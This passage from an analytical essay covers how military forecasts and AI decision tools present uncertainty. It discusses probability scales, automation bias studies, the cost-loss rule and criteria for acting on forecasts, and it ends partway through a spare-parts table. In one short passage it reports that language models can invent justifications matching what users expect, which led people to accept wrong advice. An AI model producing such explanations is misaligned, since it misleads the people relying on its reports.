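American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Later amendments to the directive deal with matters such as training and complaints. The British scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for government analysts. The current version is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

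| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | About 55–75% |
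| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

On the American scale, neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for exactly 50%. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, developed the first version of the British scale in the early 2000s and has used the scale in its public assessments of the war in Ukraine.

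PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so numbers can make them look too precise. This argument is weaker for a forecasting tool, which calculates its probabilities and can build a record of how often they were right. A figure like 37.2% may still look more exact than it is, but staff can round it to 40% or report "35 to 45%".

Some analysts find even seven steps too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst proposes four, and says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the official scale. The writer also complains that the current US scale demands distinctions of five percentage points, but only the steps at its two ends are that narrow, and the widest cover 25 points.

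Wide steps cost surprisingly little accuracy. If an analyst's probabilities are spread evenly over a 25-point step, and readers always assume the middle of it, the average Brier score (where lower is better) gets worse by

0.25² / 12 ≈ 0.005

The loss of precision matters more for rare disasters. A 1% and a 5% chance of losing a brigade are both called "remote", but the expected loss is five times as large at 5%. A scale with only four steps would probably hide even bigger differences.

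### What readers make of the words

All this assumes that readers know what the words are supposed to mean. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group and estimated the probability that each person was a member. In one version, the links were labelled with words, mostly from the British scale. In the other two, the links varied in darkness or thickness. Four of the links appeared twice, to check whether participants gave the same answer both times.

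The participants' estimates followed the intended probabilities better with words than with thickness, but not measurably better than with darkness. In all three versions, estimates varied widely between people, and individuals weren't fully consistent in their own estimates. Their interpretations of the words did not fully match the official ranges. English was a foreign language for these participants, which may have made the words harder to interpret, but it is also a foreign language for much of NATO.

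Dhami and colleagues also review earlier research, which found similar results among native speakers. Official definitions have helped little, because people cannot easily set aside what a word already means to them. Analysts read terms meant for chances below 10% as meaning much higher chances. Words can also sound like advice. A commander may take "unlikely" as a suggestion to relax and "realistic possibility" as a suggestion to prepare, although both can mean 40%.

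These misreadings can reduce accuracy more than wide steps in the probability scale do. If an analyst writes "likely" to mean 70% and the commander reads it as 90%, the expected Brier score gets worse by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, about eight times the loss from a 25-point step. The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the word.

### Likelihood and confidence

A probability does not show how strong the evidence behind it is. A coin known to be fair and an unfamiliar coin both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After three heads in a row, the chance is still 50% for the fair coin, but 80% for the unfamiliar one if every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start.

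Intelligence agencies call this second quality confidence. PHIA rates it as high, moderate or low, based on the information, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Confidence matters to a commander who can wait. Another day of drone flights may change a 50% forecast a lot if the staff has low confidence in it, but may add nothing if their confidence is high.

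ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A busy reader could easily take "we have high confidence that an attack is possible" to mean that an attack is highly likely. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that senior readers had complained about such sentences, and that the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, stated confidence levels without explaining them. Most agencies later agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for assigning them, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

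Separate sentences don't make the two ideas independent. The National Intelligence University gives the example of a report that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, followed by a statement of low confidence, and calls this combination nonsensical. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the forecast is 97%, and a new report might cut it to 50%. Even if every other possible report would raise the forecast to 100%, the chance *x* of the bad report has to satisfy

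0.5*x* + 1 × (1 − *x*) = 0.97

so *x* is 6%. An analyst who thinks the bad report is more likely than that should already be giving less than 97%.

AI tools use "confidence" in a third sense. When a screen shows "confidence: 88%", the figure is usually the model's probability that its answer is right. The agencies would call this a likelihood, and the model may have based it on a single doubtful informant. Labelling the figure "probability" would avoid the confusion.

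### "In 90% of cases like this"

Probasco and colleagues propose replacing "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with the share of past cases in which unrest followed the same indicators within a certain number of weeks. They call this "awareness" rather than prediction, and think it gives users a more nuanced view of the risk.

The new wording is better because it identifies the indicators the tool used, sets a time limit, and can be checked against the records today. It also prompts readers to ask whether this case resembles the old ones. But a commander who reads it will probably still conclude that the chance of unrest is 90%, even though the display no longer states that prediction.

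A probability estimated from past cases may be badly wrong if there are few of them. If unrest followed in 9 cases out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, so the tool's screen should show "9 of 10" instead of "90%".

Software can also find indicators that seem accurate only by luck. Suppose unrest followed in half of all past cases, and the software can choose from 20 indicators, none of which has any predictive value. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of them. If each set of three matches ten past cases, the chance that unrest followed in at least nine of the ten is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. The software would therefore find about 12 worthless sets that seem right at least 90% of the time. Testing these sets on cases the software had not searched would expose most of them.

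The records may also be incomplete. Historians and journalists look for warning signs after an uprising, but seldom after a quiet month. If the same signs appeared on 20 other occasions that went unrecorded because nothing happened, then uprisings followed them in 9 of 30 cases, or 30%, rather than in 9 of 10.

Even a long and complete record can mislead if the present case differs from the past ones. Probasco and colleagues warn, for example, against judging the public mood across the Middle East with software optimised for only one dialect of Arabic. An enemy who knows the indicators can also fake them. The frequency of an outcome in the record is a good starting point for a forecast, but someone still has to decide how far the forecast should depart from it.

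### What a full report looks like

Suppose the screen for the river crossing shows only "Enemy crossing: 40%". A full report would look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Event | At least 100 enemy soldiers cross the river between the two road bridges |
| Time limit | Sunday, 18:00 |
| Probability | 40% |
| Base rate | 10% a week (30 crossings in 300 weekly records from six river sectors) |
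| Record on similar forecasts | The tool has given 35–45% on 20 earlier occasions, and crossings followed 9 times. The true rate for such forecasts could be anywhere from 23% to 68%. |
| Age of the data | Newest drone images: 6 hours. Newest intercepted message: 4 days. |
| Main assumption | The bridging equipment near the river is real. If it is a decoy, the probability is about 10%. |
| What would change the forecast | Up: more artillery arrives. Down: the bridging equipment leaves. |
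| Warning | Tested from April to November only. **Do not use this forecast if the river freezes, which may happen on Friday.** |

The base rate shows that 40% is four times the usual risk, which neither "unlikely" nor "realistic possibility" conveys. The record shows that the tool's 40% has been roughly right so far, but that 20 forecasts are too few to be sure. The line about the decoy lets the commander adjust the figure. If the intelligence officer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the equipment is fake, the probability becomes

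2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%

The rules for human analysts already cover most of these items. ODNI asks for the causes of uncertainty (including how current the information is), the main assumptions, what follows if they are wrong, and the signs that would change a judgment. PHIA, in its common analytical standards, asks analysts to separate judgments that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. The most obvious omission from ordinary intelligence reports is the track record on similar forecasts, which a tool can supply automatically.

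For a quantity, the report needs a range and the probability attached to it. "The division will need 310 to 420 tonnes of fuel" is of little use to a supply officer who doesn't know whether the true figure falls outside such ranges one time in ten or every other time. "80% range: 310 to 420 tonnes; 41 of the last 50 ranges contained the true figure" answers that. (A good record also requires the ranges to be narrow, which is why they need a proper score.)

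Commanders don't have time to read nine lines for every forecast during a battle. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British analysts should communicate the uncertainty of intelligence that draws on AI. According to a summary by techUK (2024), a technology trade association, it recommends a layered approach, in which decision-makers get an assessment that non-specialists can understand, and those with more expertise can ask for details of the system's performance and limits. It also recommends that PHIA develop standard terms for AI-related limitations. PHIA's 2025 public explanation of its scale does not mention AI.

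Presenting uncertainty in layers is sensible, but the top layer should always show the event, the time limit, the probability and any warning. If a warning about a frozen river is two clicks away, a tired officer will see only "40%".

### When a tool should give no number

Once the river freezes, the tool should stop giving a figure for the chance of an enemy crossing. The figure relies partly on sightings of bridging equipment, which soldiers don't need to walk across thick ice. If the enemy sent the equipment away, the tool would lower the figure just as crossing became easier.

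Benk and Sokol (2026) conclude more generally, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, that matching people's trust to a tool's accuracy is a useful goal only for small-world problems, in which people can list all the possible outcomes. In large-world problems, they can't. In the paper's example, a hiker in a storm asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker might have done better to turn back or wait, but comparing the two paths could not show this.

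Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it probably rules out too much if people apply it strictly. Many large-world problems contain small questions with clear answers, such as whether 100 soldiers will cross by Sunday, and AI systems have forecast comparable public questions about as well as the best people. The danger is that people will answer the small question and neglect the large one. A commander who sees "40%" may stop asking what else the enemy could do with the same troops.

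There is also a case against declining too readily to give an estimate. ODNI tells analysts that they "should not avoid difficult judgments" just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The commander has to decide by Friday, and will assume some probability whether or not the staff supplies one. Even "somewhere between 20% and 60%" is better than no estimate if it comes from a person who knows the enemy and has walked on river ice. A tool whose inputs have lost their meaning has no such knowledge to base an estimate on.

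A reasonable rule is that a tool should give no estimate if nobody has defined the event clearly enough to check whether it happened, or if nobody has tested the tool in conditions like the present ones. If its past forecasts on a subject were no better than the base rate, it should show the base rate instead. The staff should also count how often the tool gives no estimate, because skipping hard cases makes a tool look more accurate than it is.

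When a tool gives no forecast, the screen has to explain why. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgment contradicts it. People make errors of commission when they act on bad advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. An officer could easily mistake a blank space for an absence of danger and fail to act. A message such as "No forecast: river frozen, tool untested on ice" is much safer.

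### What happens when people see the numbers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test officials' long-standing worry that precise probabilities would make decision-makers overconfident or reckless. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those whose estimates were poorest.

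These results are consistent if reading a number and producing one are different skills. An army could give its commanders numbers, and train and score the people who produce them. But the study does not show that the cautious decisions were better. If a risky raid is the right choice, a commander who hesitates because of a reported "60%" makes a worse decision than one who reads "likely" and goes ahead.

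Research on AI displays is more mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people who saw an AI system's uncertainty slowed down, were less likely to rely on the system when they shouldn't, and made better decisions with it. The effect depended on the users, the task and the format. Most of those systems sorted things into categories, so a single probability was enough, but a language model's answer may contain ten claims, some much less certain than others.

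Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays with different amounts of detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw one uncertainty number for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the argument with a number for each step. A fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. Participants could also search the web.

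The most detailed display, the shaded words, made people less critical, and they agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less of their own checking on the web. None of the displays reliably made the final answers more accurate.

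This may be partly because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty. These often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong, so participants may have had little useful information to act on. Shaded words are also easy to misread, because the shading shows only where the model gave substantial probability to more than one next word. It may mark "unit" because "battalion" was also likely, yet leave a false location unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. The participants were not soldiers, and the model, GPT-4o mini, is old. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test a display on its users before adding more detail to it.

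Explanations carry a similar risk. Probasco and colleagues point out that language models can invent justifications that match what the user expects. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

### A cautious display that taught people better

A display can also affect people's judgments after the tool is gone, which matters to an army that expects its networks to fail in combat. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They first practised with the right answers, then saw an AI system's prediction after making each of their own, and then judged new images alone.

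The AI system was correct about 94% of the time. Three groups saw the same underlying predictions in different forms. The first saw probabilities that were cautious for such an accurate system. The second saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted category.

People were far too certain at first. Nearly half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they put only about 69% of the cells in the right category. Miscalibration (the part of the Brier score that comes from stating the wrong probabilities) fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities, and hardly changed in the other two. All three groups became slightly better at classifying the cells, by similar amounts. So people seem to have learned from the cautious display mainly to be less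 certain, rather than to recognise cancer better.

This result is more useful for training, where the aim is to improve the officer's own judgment, than for operations. It doesn't justify making tools understate their certainty in operations, because if a tool that is right 94% of the time shows 70% confidence, an officer may overrule it when it is right. The same paper cites an experiment in which people's confidence moved towards the AI system's average confidence while they worked with it, which made the overconfident majority even worse calibrated. A very accurate tool might therefore leave its users overconfident when it fails.

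### Too much trust and too little

Distrusting an automated system can be as dangerous as trusting it blindly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Researchers call such rejection of good automated advice "algorithm aversion".

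In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, which is known as automation bias, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. Only 25 of the 9,000 could answer both of the survey's factual questions about AI. Most people have since become familiar with language models, so levels of trust may well have changed.

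Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only the trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

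The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, which matters because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even if it is sometimes wrong. It is less clear what caused the gap, because the cadets had military training and knew more about AI, but they were also all studying at one American academy and took part three years later.

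Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure probably overstates distrust by a wide margin, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a filter for cases of disagreement. About 44% of the cadets' 2,360 trials included AI advice, and half of those were easy, which makes about 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include almost all of them. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets are less prone to automation bias than other young people, but it doesn't show how common undue distrust is.

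Participants read either that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that testing had been extensive, and in 4.6% when it was still under way. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). In this experiment, the label was no guide to whether the advice was right, because the advice was equally accurate either way. But the result suggests that people with some training pay attention to a tool's test record when they see it, whereas others may need someone to explain why it matters.

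More accurate tools may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. After a hundred correct forecasts, few people will check the next one carefully. A display that clearly marks unusual cases, such as the frozen river, is therefore most valuable with highly accurate tools.

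Orders can affect decisions more than any display of uncertainty does. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, and that policy then changed. "We didn't go through them one by one," a source said of the later period. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. In both accounts, the operators' superiors made the important choice before any operator looked at a screen.

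## When is a forecast good enough to act on?

A forecast that is wrong quite often is still worth using if people who act on it do better on average than they would without it. How accurate it needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Meteorologists have had a simple rule for this since the early twentieth century.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that moving supplies out of a depot costs 1, and that an attack on the depot would destroy supplies worth 5. Moving them costs 1 whether or not the enemy attacks. Leaving them costs 5 if the enemy attacks and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of an attack is *p*, leaving them costs 5*p* on average. Moving them is cheaper whenever *p* is above 1/5, or 20%. In general, an action that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* is worthwhile when

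*p* > *C* / *L*

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson derives this rule for weather forecasts and shows that *L* should include only the loss that the action prevents. If the enemy would destroy three-fifths of the supplies whether or not they were moved, moving them would save only 2, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%.

Suppose the true chance of an attack is 30%, but a tool gives 10%. The commander leaves the supplies where they are, for an average loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, instead of the loss of 1 from moving them. A forecast of 90% would be much further from the truth, but the commander would move the supplies, which is the better choice. For this decision, the forecast only has to be on the same side of 20% as the true chance.

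The same forecast can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. When the officials in Friedman's survey gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. Suppose an analyst with that record gives a 90% chance of an attack. One commander is thinking of moving the supplies, and another is thinking of attacking the enemy first, which would cost 20 and prevent a loss of 25:

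| Decision | Threshold | Cost of acting | Average loss from not acting, if the true chance is 57% | Choice based on "90%" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the supplies | 20% | 1 | 2.85 | Move | Move |
| Attack first | 80% | 20 | 14.25 | Attack | Wait |

### What a forecast is worth to different users

Richardson measures how much a forecast saves compared with the cheaper of two simple policies, always protecting or never protecting. The forecast's value is that saving as a share of what a perfect forecast would save.

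Take the base alarm that catches 90% of attacks and stays silent on 90% of quiet days, where attacks come on 1% of days. Say that doubling the guard costs 1 a day and prevents all the damage from an attack. These are the average costs per day:

| Policy | If an attack costs 5 | If an attack costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never double the guard | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Always double the guard | 1 | 1 |
| Double it when the alarm sounds | 0.113 | 0.158 |
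| Double it only before real attacks (perfect forecast) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If an attack would cause a loss of 5 units, a commander who acts on the alarm loses more than twice as much as one who turns it off. If an attack would cause a loss of 50 units, the same alarm provides 70% of the value of a perfect forecast. The alarm is equally accurate in both cases, so commanders can't tell from its advertised accuracy alone whether to act on it.

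Many real users should act on probabilities that sound low. Richardson cites estimates of *C* / *L* between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A general score can also understate how useful a forecast is to such users. ECMWF's forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead, from the winter of 2001–02, had a Brier score only 6% better than a constant base-rate forecast, but they could have given some users with a low *C* / *L* around 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) tests newer learned and physics-based weather models on decisions in farming, civil protection and renewable energy, to find out how far good calibration leads to good choices.

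A forecaster who only answers yes or no has to pick a threshold without knowing what the user stands to lose. *A Review of Operational Ensemble Forecasting Efforts in the United States Air Force* (2021) quotes a 1967 complaint about officers who refuse to accept probabilities: "this attitude makes the forecaster—not the operator—the decision-maker." According to the review, Air Force regulations still required yes-or-no weather information in 2021, although users surveyed in 2020 reported that a measure of confidence was also wanted for 89% of the missions they supported.

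### Where the rule breaks down

The rule adds up all losses on a single scale, but there is no agreed way to measure harm to other people on it. Richardson shows that users can build a scale without money by ranking the possible outcomes and saying which gambles between them they would accept. But that scale reflects the commander's preferences, and a family living next to the target has no say in them. The law of war also forbids some actions regardless of the total.

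The rule also minimises the average cost over many decisions. A commander who moves supplies needlessly four times and saves them the fifth time can break even, but a government that starts a war because of a false warning can't make up for it with later correct decisions. Richardson notes that people who fear a large loss will protect themselves at probabilities below *C* / *L*. For storms, this caution always favours acting, but it may favour waiting when the action is a first strike, because the strike itself could cause the largest loss.

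An enemy, unlike a storm, might also respond to protective measures. With a 30% chance of an attack, leaving the supplies costs 1.5 on average and moving them costs 1. But if the enemy sees the trucks and has a 10% chance of destroying the whole load on the road, moving the supplies costs 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 on average, the same as leaving them.

The probability itself may be uncertain. Suppose the 30% is the average of two equally credible opinions, 10% and 50%. If the commander has to decide tonight, only the average matters, and moving the supplies is still right. But suppose a drone flight could show which opinion is correct before the enemy has time to attack. The commander would leave the supplies if the chance was 10%, for an average loss of 0.5, and move them if it was 50%, for a loss of 1. The average loss would be 0.75, compared with 1 for moving them without the flight, so the flight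 is worth up to 0.25. If nobody can say how credible the two opinions are, the commander has no average to use and can't apply the rule.

Finally, people may stop obeying a correct rule. If a calibrated tool gives exactly 20%, four out of five moves will turn out to be unnecessary, and a staff that has moved the same crates four times for nothing may ignore the fifth warning. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes this loss of trust in its calculations, as well as losses that build on each other, and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on what analysts assume about this compounding.

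### Scope, data and the people using the tool

The cost-loss rule requires a credible probability. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) offers commanders a framework for judging whether a tool can supply one. The framework covers the tool's scope, its data, and how people and the machine work together.

Scope means the uses for which developers built and tested the tool. Assessing it under the framework involves checking whether conditions have changed since then, whether the predictions rest on physical laws or on human behaviour, and how much of the uncertainty cannot be reduced. The framework also treats too much flexibility as a risk. A language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice what the summary missed. Some vendors have demonstrated an all-purpose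 "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. Users who see it do some of these tasks well will probably trust it with the rest.

The framework's questions about data cover quality, bias and scarcity. Commanders often lack accurate data even about their own forces, because some units have poor radio links while a single sensor elsewhere floods the system with reports. Social media posts are weak evidence of a coming uprising, since people who post may not be typical and may not do what they write. But waiting for complete data does not solve the problem. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule, made famous by the American general Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40% of the information but will often act too late after waiting for more than 70%.

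The last part of the framework covers invented explanations from language models, human biases such as automation bias, and the habits of organisations. An army that buys a tool to save time may cut staff and demand faster decisions before anyone knows whether the tool can do their work.

An army can test some of this, but not all:

| Area | What an army can test | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
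| Scope | Accuracy in each season, region and type of mission; whether the software blocks uses outside its scope | Whether the next battle will resemble the tests |
| Data | Age, gaps and sources; accuracy when testers plant decoys | Whether the enemy has found a trick that no tester thought of |
| People and machine | How often trained operators accept wrong advice or reject correct advice | Whether they would do the same after three nights without sleep; how many errors are acceptable in return for speed |

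Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations, all of them about people and organisations rather than software:

1. Commanders should decide when, where and for what a unit may use a tool, and be able to withdraw permission as conditions change. The US Navy already does this with its Close-in Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself but only under strict conditions.
2. Operators should train in the classroom and in practice. Those involved in lethal decisions could have to pass an examination before their commander qualifies them.
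3. Leaders should certify the whole unit, and do so repeatedly. The unit should log how it uses the tool and share the results with data scientists and testers.
4. Each unit should have a "Responsible AI officer", similar to a weapons safety officer, who advises operators and reports problems.
5. Armed forces should keep a central record of incidents and publish some of them. Openness could also help if another country mistakes a software failure for an attack.

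The third and fifth recommendations depend on each other. Ten wrong warnings are a very poor result in 50 uses but may be an excellent one in 5,000, so a record of incidents means little without a log of how often people used the tool. An examination can show that an operator understands a tool, but someone still has to choose the pass mark. None of the recommendations sets a required level of accuracy. The cost-loss threshold can provide one for simple protective decisions, but not for decisions where the cost-loss rule does not apply.

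### Is reliability the wrong standard for plans?

Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability tests suit only some military tools. Pfaff defines reliability as evidence that a tool gives accurate and repeatable results in its expected conditions of use. Such tests work for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check whether the object was a tank and retrain the software if it wasn't. They also work for tools that describe the current state of supplies or maintenance.

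Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, thinks it fails for tools that write plans or predict an enemy's intentions. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and even the result may not settle whether it was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff's longer study, *Fighting with Data* (2026), discusses the American Civil War general Ulysses S. Grant. Against the accepted principles of the time, Grant left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat, and captured Vicksburg. Pfaff concedes that this may have been a gamble made under political pressure rather than a brilliant insight. Neither Grant nor his subordinate Sherman could independently estimate the chance of success, and Pfaff expects AI tools to put commanders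 in the same position more often.

In place of reliability alone, Pfaff proposes "fit", which is a property of the whole arrangement of people, software and data in a particular environment. It has three parts:

- Representational fit is whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without costing too much effort.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible, coherent explanations that suit the situation and help someone decide what to do.
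- Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback improves the next ones.

Staff would assess all three in every round of decisions and watch for signs that their understanding was diverging from events. *Fighting with Data* also adopts "cognitive resonance", which two other researchers define as a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a system's recommendations match a decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations.

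Exercise organisers can check parts of this standard. They could hide a known number of vehicles and count how many the staff find on their screens. They could also change the simulated enemy's tactics halfway through and time how long the staff take to notice. Inferential fit is much harder to test because a good deception is designed to be plausible and coherent. Judges could rate the explanations before anyone knew the outcome, and the organisers could then see whether the highly rated ones proved correct more often, but that would test reliability rather than inferential fit.

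Cognitive resonance is a poor guide to whether advice is good, because software that repeated the commander's opinion would score a perfect 1. Pfaff warns in the same study that trust based on users' experience can reinforce their biases, which is a good reason to treat resonance as a measure of how comfortable a tool is to use.

Short of a real war, the most convincing test of whether a tool suits its task would be to give several staffs the same exercise, some with the tool and some without, and compare the results. The War College has begun to experiment with language models in staff work. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites these experiments while questioning whether such models suit operational and strategic planning.

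Staff can score forecasts of enemy behaviour the way they would score a weather forecast. If they gave a probability that at least 500 soldiers would cross the river by Sunday, they can check on Monday whether it happened and score that probability. Pfaff is right that nobody can score a plan this way, but Pfaff's account of knowledge is compatible with scoring forecasts. Under that account, an analyst who called a supply depot "likely" at some location was not necessarily mistaken if nobody finds one there.

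Even a plan has parts that staff can check. According to Pfaff, Scale AI's planning tool, Donovan, would guess at movement rates instead of calculating them, as would most tools of its kind. An officer with a map and a calculator can catch a bad guess before anyone sets off. *Fighting with Data* presents fit as a complement to reliability, which is much more persuasive than presenting fit as a replacement.

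Pfaff compares a military force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison works when a force can recover from a failure and try again, but it is little help to a commander who is about to commit the only reserve.

### Six criteria

These sources approach the problem differently, but together they support six criteria for acting on a forecast:

1. The question has a definite answer, and it is the question the decision depends on. US Air Force forecasters once thought their ensemble's probabilities of strong wind were too low, because the ensemble gave the chance for each hour and their warnings covered several hours. A 10% chance in each of six hours could mean anything from 10% to 47% for the whole period, depending on how closely the hours are linked.
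2. The tool has a scored record in similar conditions. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cite a press report on a US Air Force targeting tool whose estimate of its own success rate was 90%, when the true rate was closer to 25%.
3. It does better than a simple baseline, such as the base rate or last month's figure.
4. Its probabilities or ranges are calibrated, above all near the threshold for the decision. If a commander will act at 20%, it matters little whether the tool's 70% should have been 80%.
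5. It detects unfamiliar cases. Balis and O'Neill suggest software that alerts the operator when its inputs begin to differ from those it has seen before. They also mention a proposal for "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the repeated checks that keep an aircraft fit to fly.
6. The decision can survive an error. Someone has to ask what happens if the forecast is wrong, and whether there will be time to put it right.

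Balis and O'Neill describe five kinds of trust: in the purpose, the data, the process, the output and the organisation. They treat total trust as the product of the five, so if any one is zero, the total is zero. That rule is too strict for the six criteria here. A tool with no record may still be good enough for choosing which of two equally safe roads a convoy takes, because a mistake would do almost no harm. The worse a tool does on the first five criteria, the more the decision must depend on the sixth.

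### A storm, a spare part and an attack

| Criterion | Storm at an air base | Spare parts for a division | Attack on a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite question | Yes, if place and time match the decision | Yes | Possible, but it may leave out other kinds of attack |
| Record in similar conditions | Long, except for extremes | Long in peacetime, short in a new war | Usually too short |
| Better than a baseline | Usually, and easy to test | Easy to test | Seldom known |
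| Calibrated | Testable and correctable | Testable and correctable | Hard to show for rare attacks |
| Detects unfamiliar cases | Partly | Yes, if the staff track actual use | Poorly, because an enemy can imitate a familiar case |
| Survivable error | Usually | Yes, with a reserve | Yes for extra guards, no for a first strike |

In April 2012, the US Air Force flew aircraft worth $640 million out of McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas on the morning of a forecast tornado outbreak. A tornado struck the base late that evening. According to the Air Force review, the decision was partly due to the ensemble's performance in an outbreak a year earlier, when it had given a chance above zero for every tornado in the area it covered. That test alone is weak, since a forecast of 1% everywhere would also pass it. More impressively, the ensemble had shown hourly chances above 20% over a broad area 42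 hours ahead.

However, the ensemble forecasts tornadoes anywhere within 20 nautical miles, and the commander needs to know the chance of one hitting the base. Suppose the forecast is 20%, the base is 2 miles wide, and a tornado would cross the whole 40-mile-wide circle at a random point. About one in 20 such tornadoes would hit the base, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. If a hit would destroy all the aircraft, evacuation is worth up to 1% of their $640 million value, or $6.4 million. If it would destroy only a tenth of their value, evacuation is worth up to $640,000. The review calls the cost of evacuation significant but gives no figure. Still, a needless evacuation is a recoverable error, because the aircraft fly back the next day.

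A spare-parts forecast does well on most of the criteria in peacetime. Balis and O'Neill note that outputs about one's own forces are the easiest to verify, and a division that uses hundreds of kinds of parts gets hundreds of results every month. The cost-loss rule can even set the size of the stock. Suppose that carrying a spare gearbox costs 1, and being one short costs 5. The division should keep adding gearboxes as long as the chance of needing the next one is above 20%:

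| Gearboxes | Chance of needing at least this many |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 12 | 30% |
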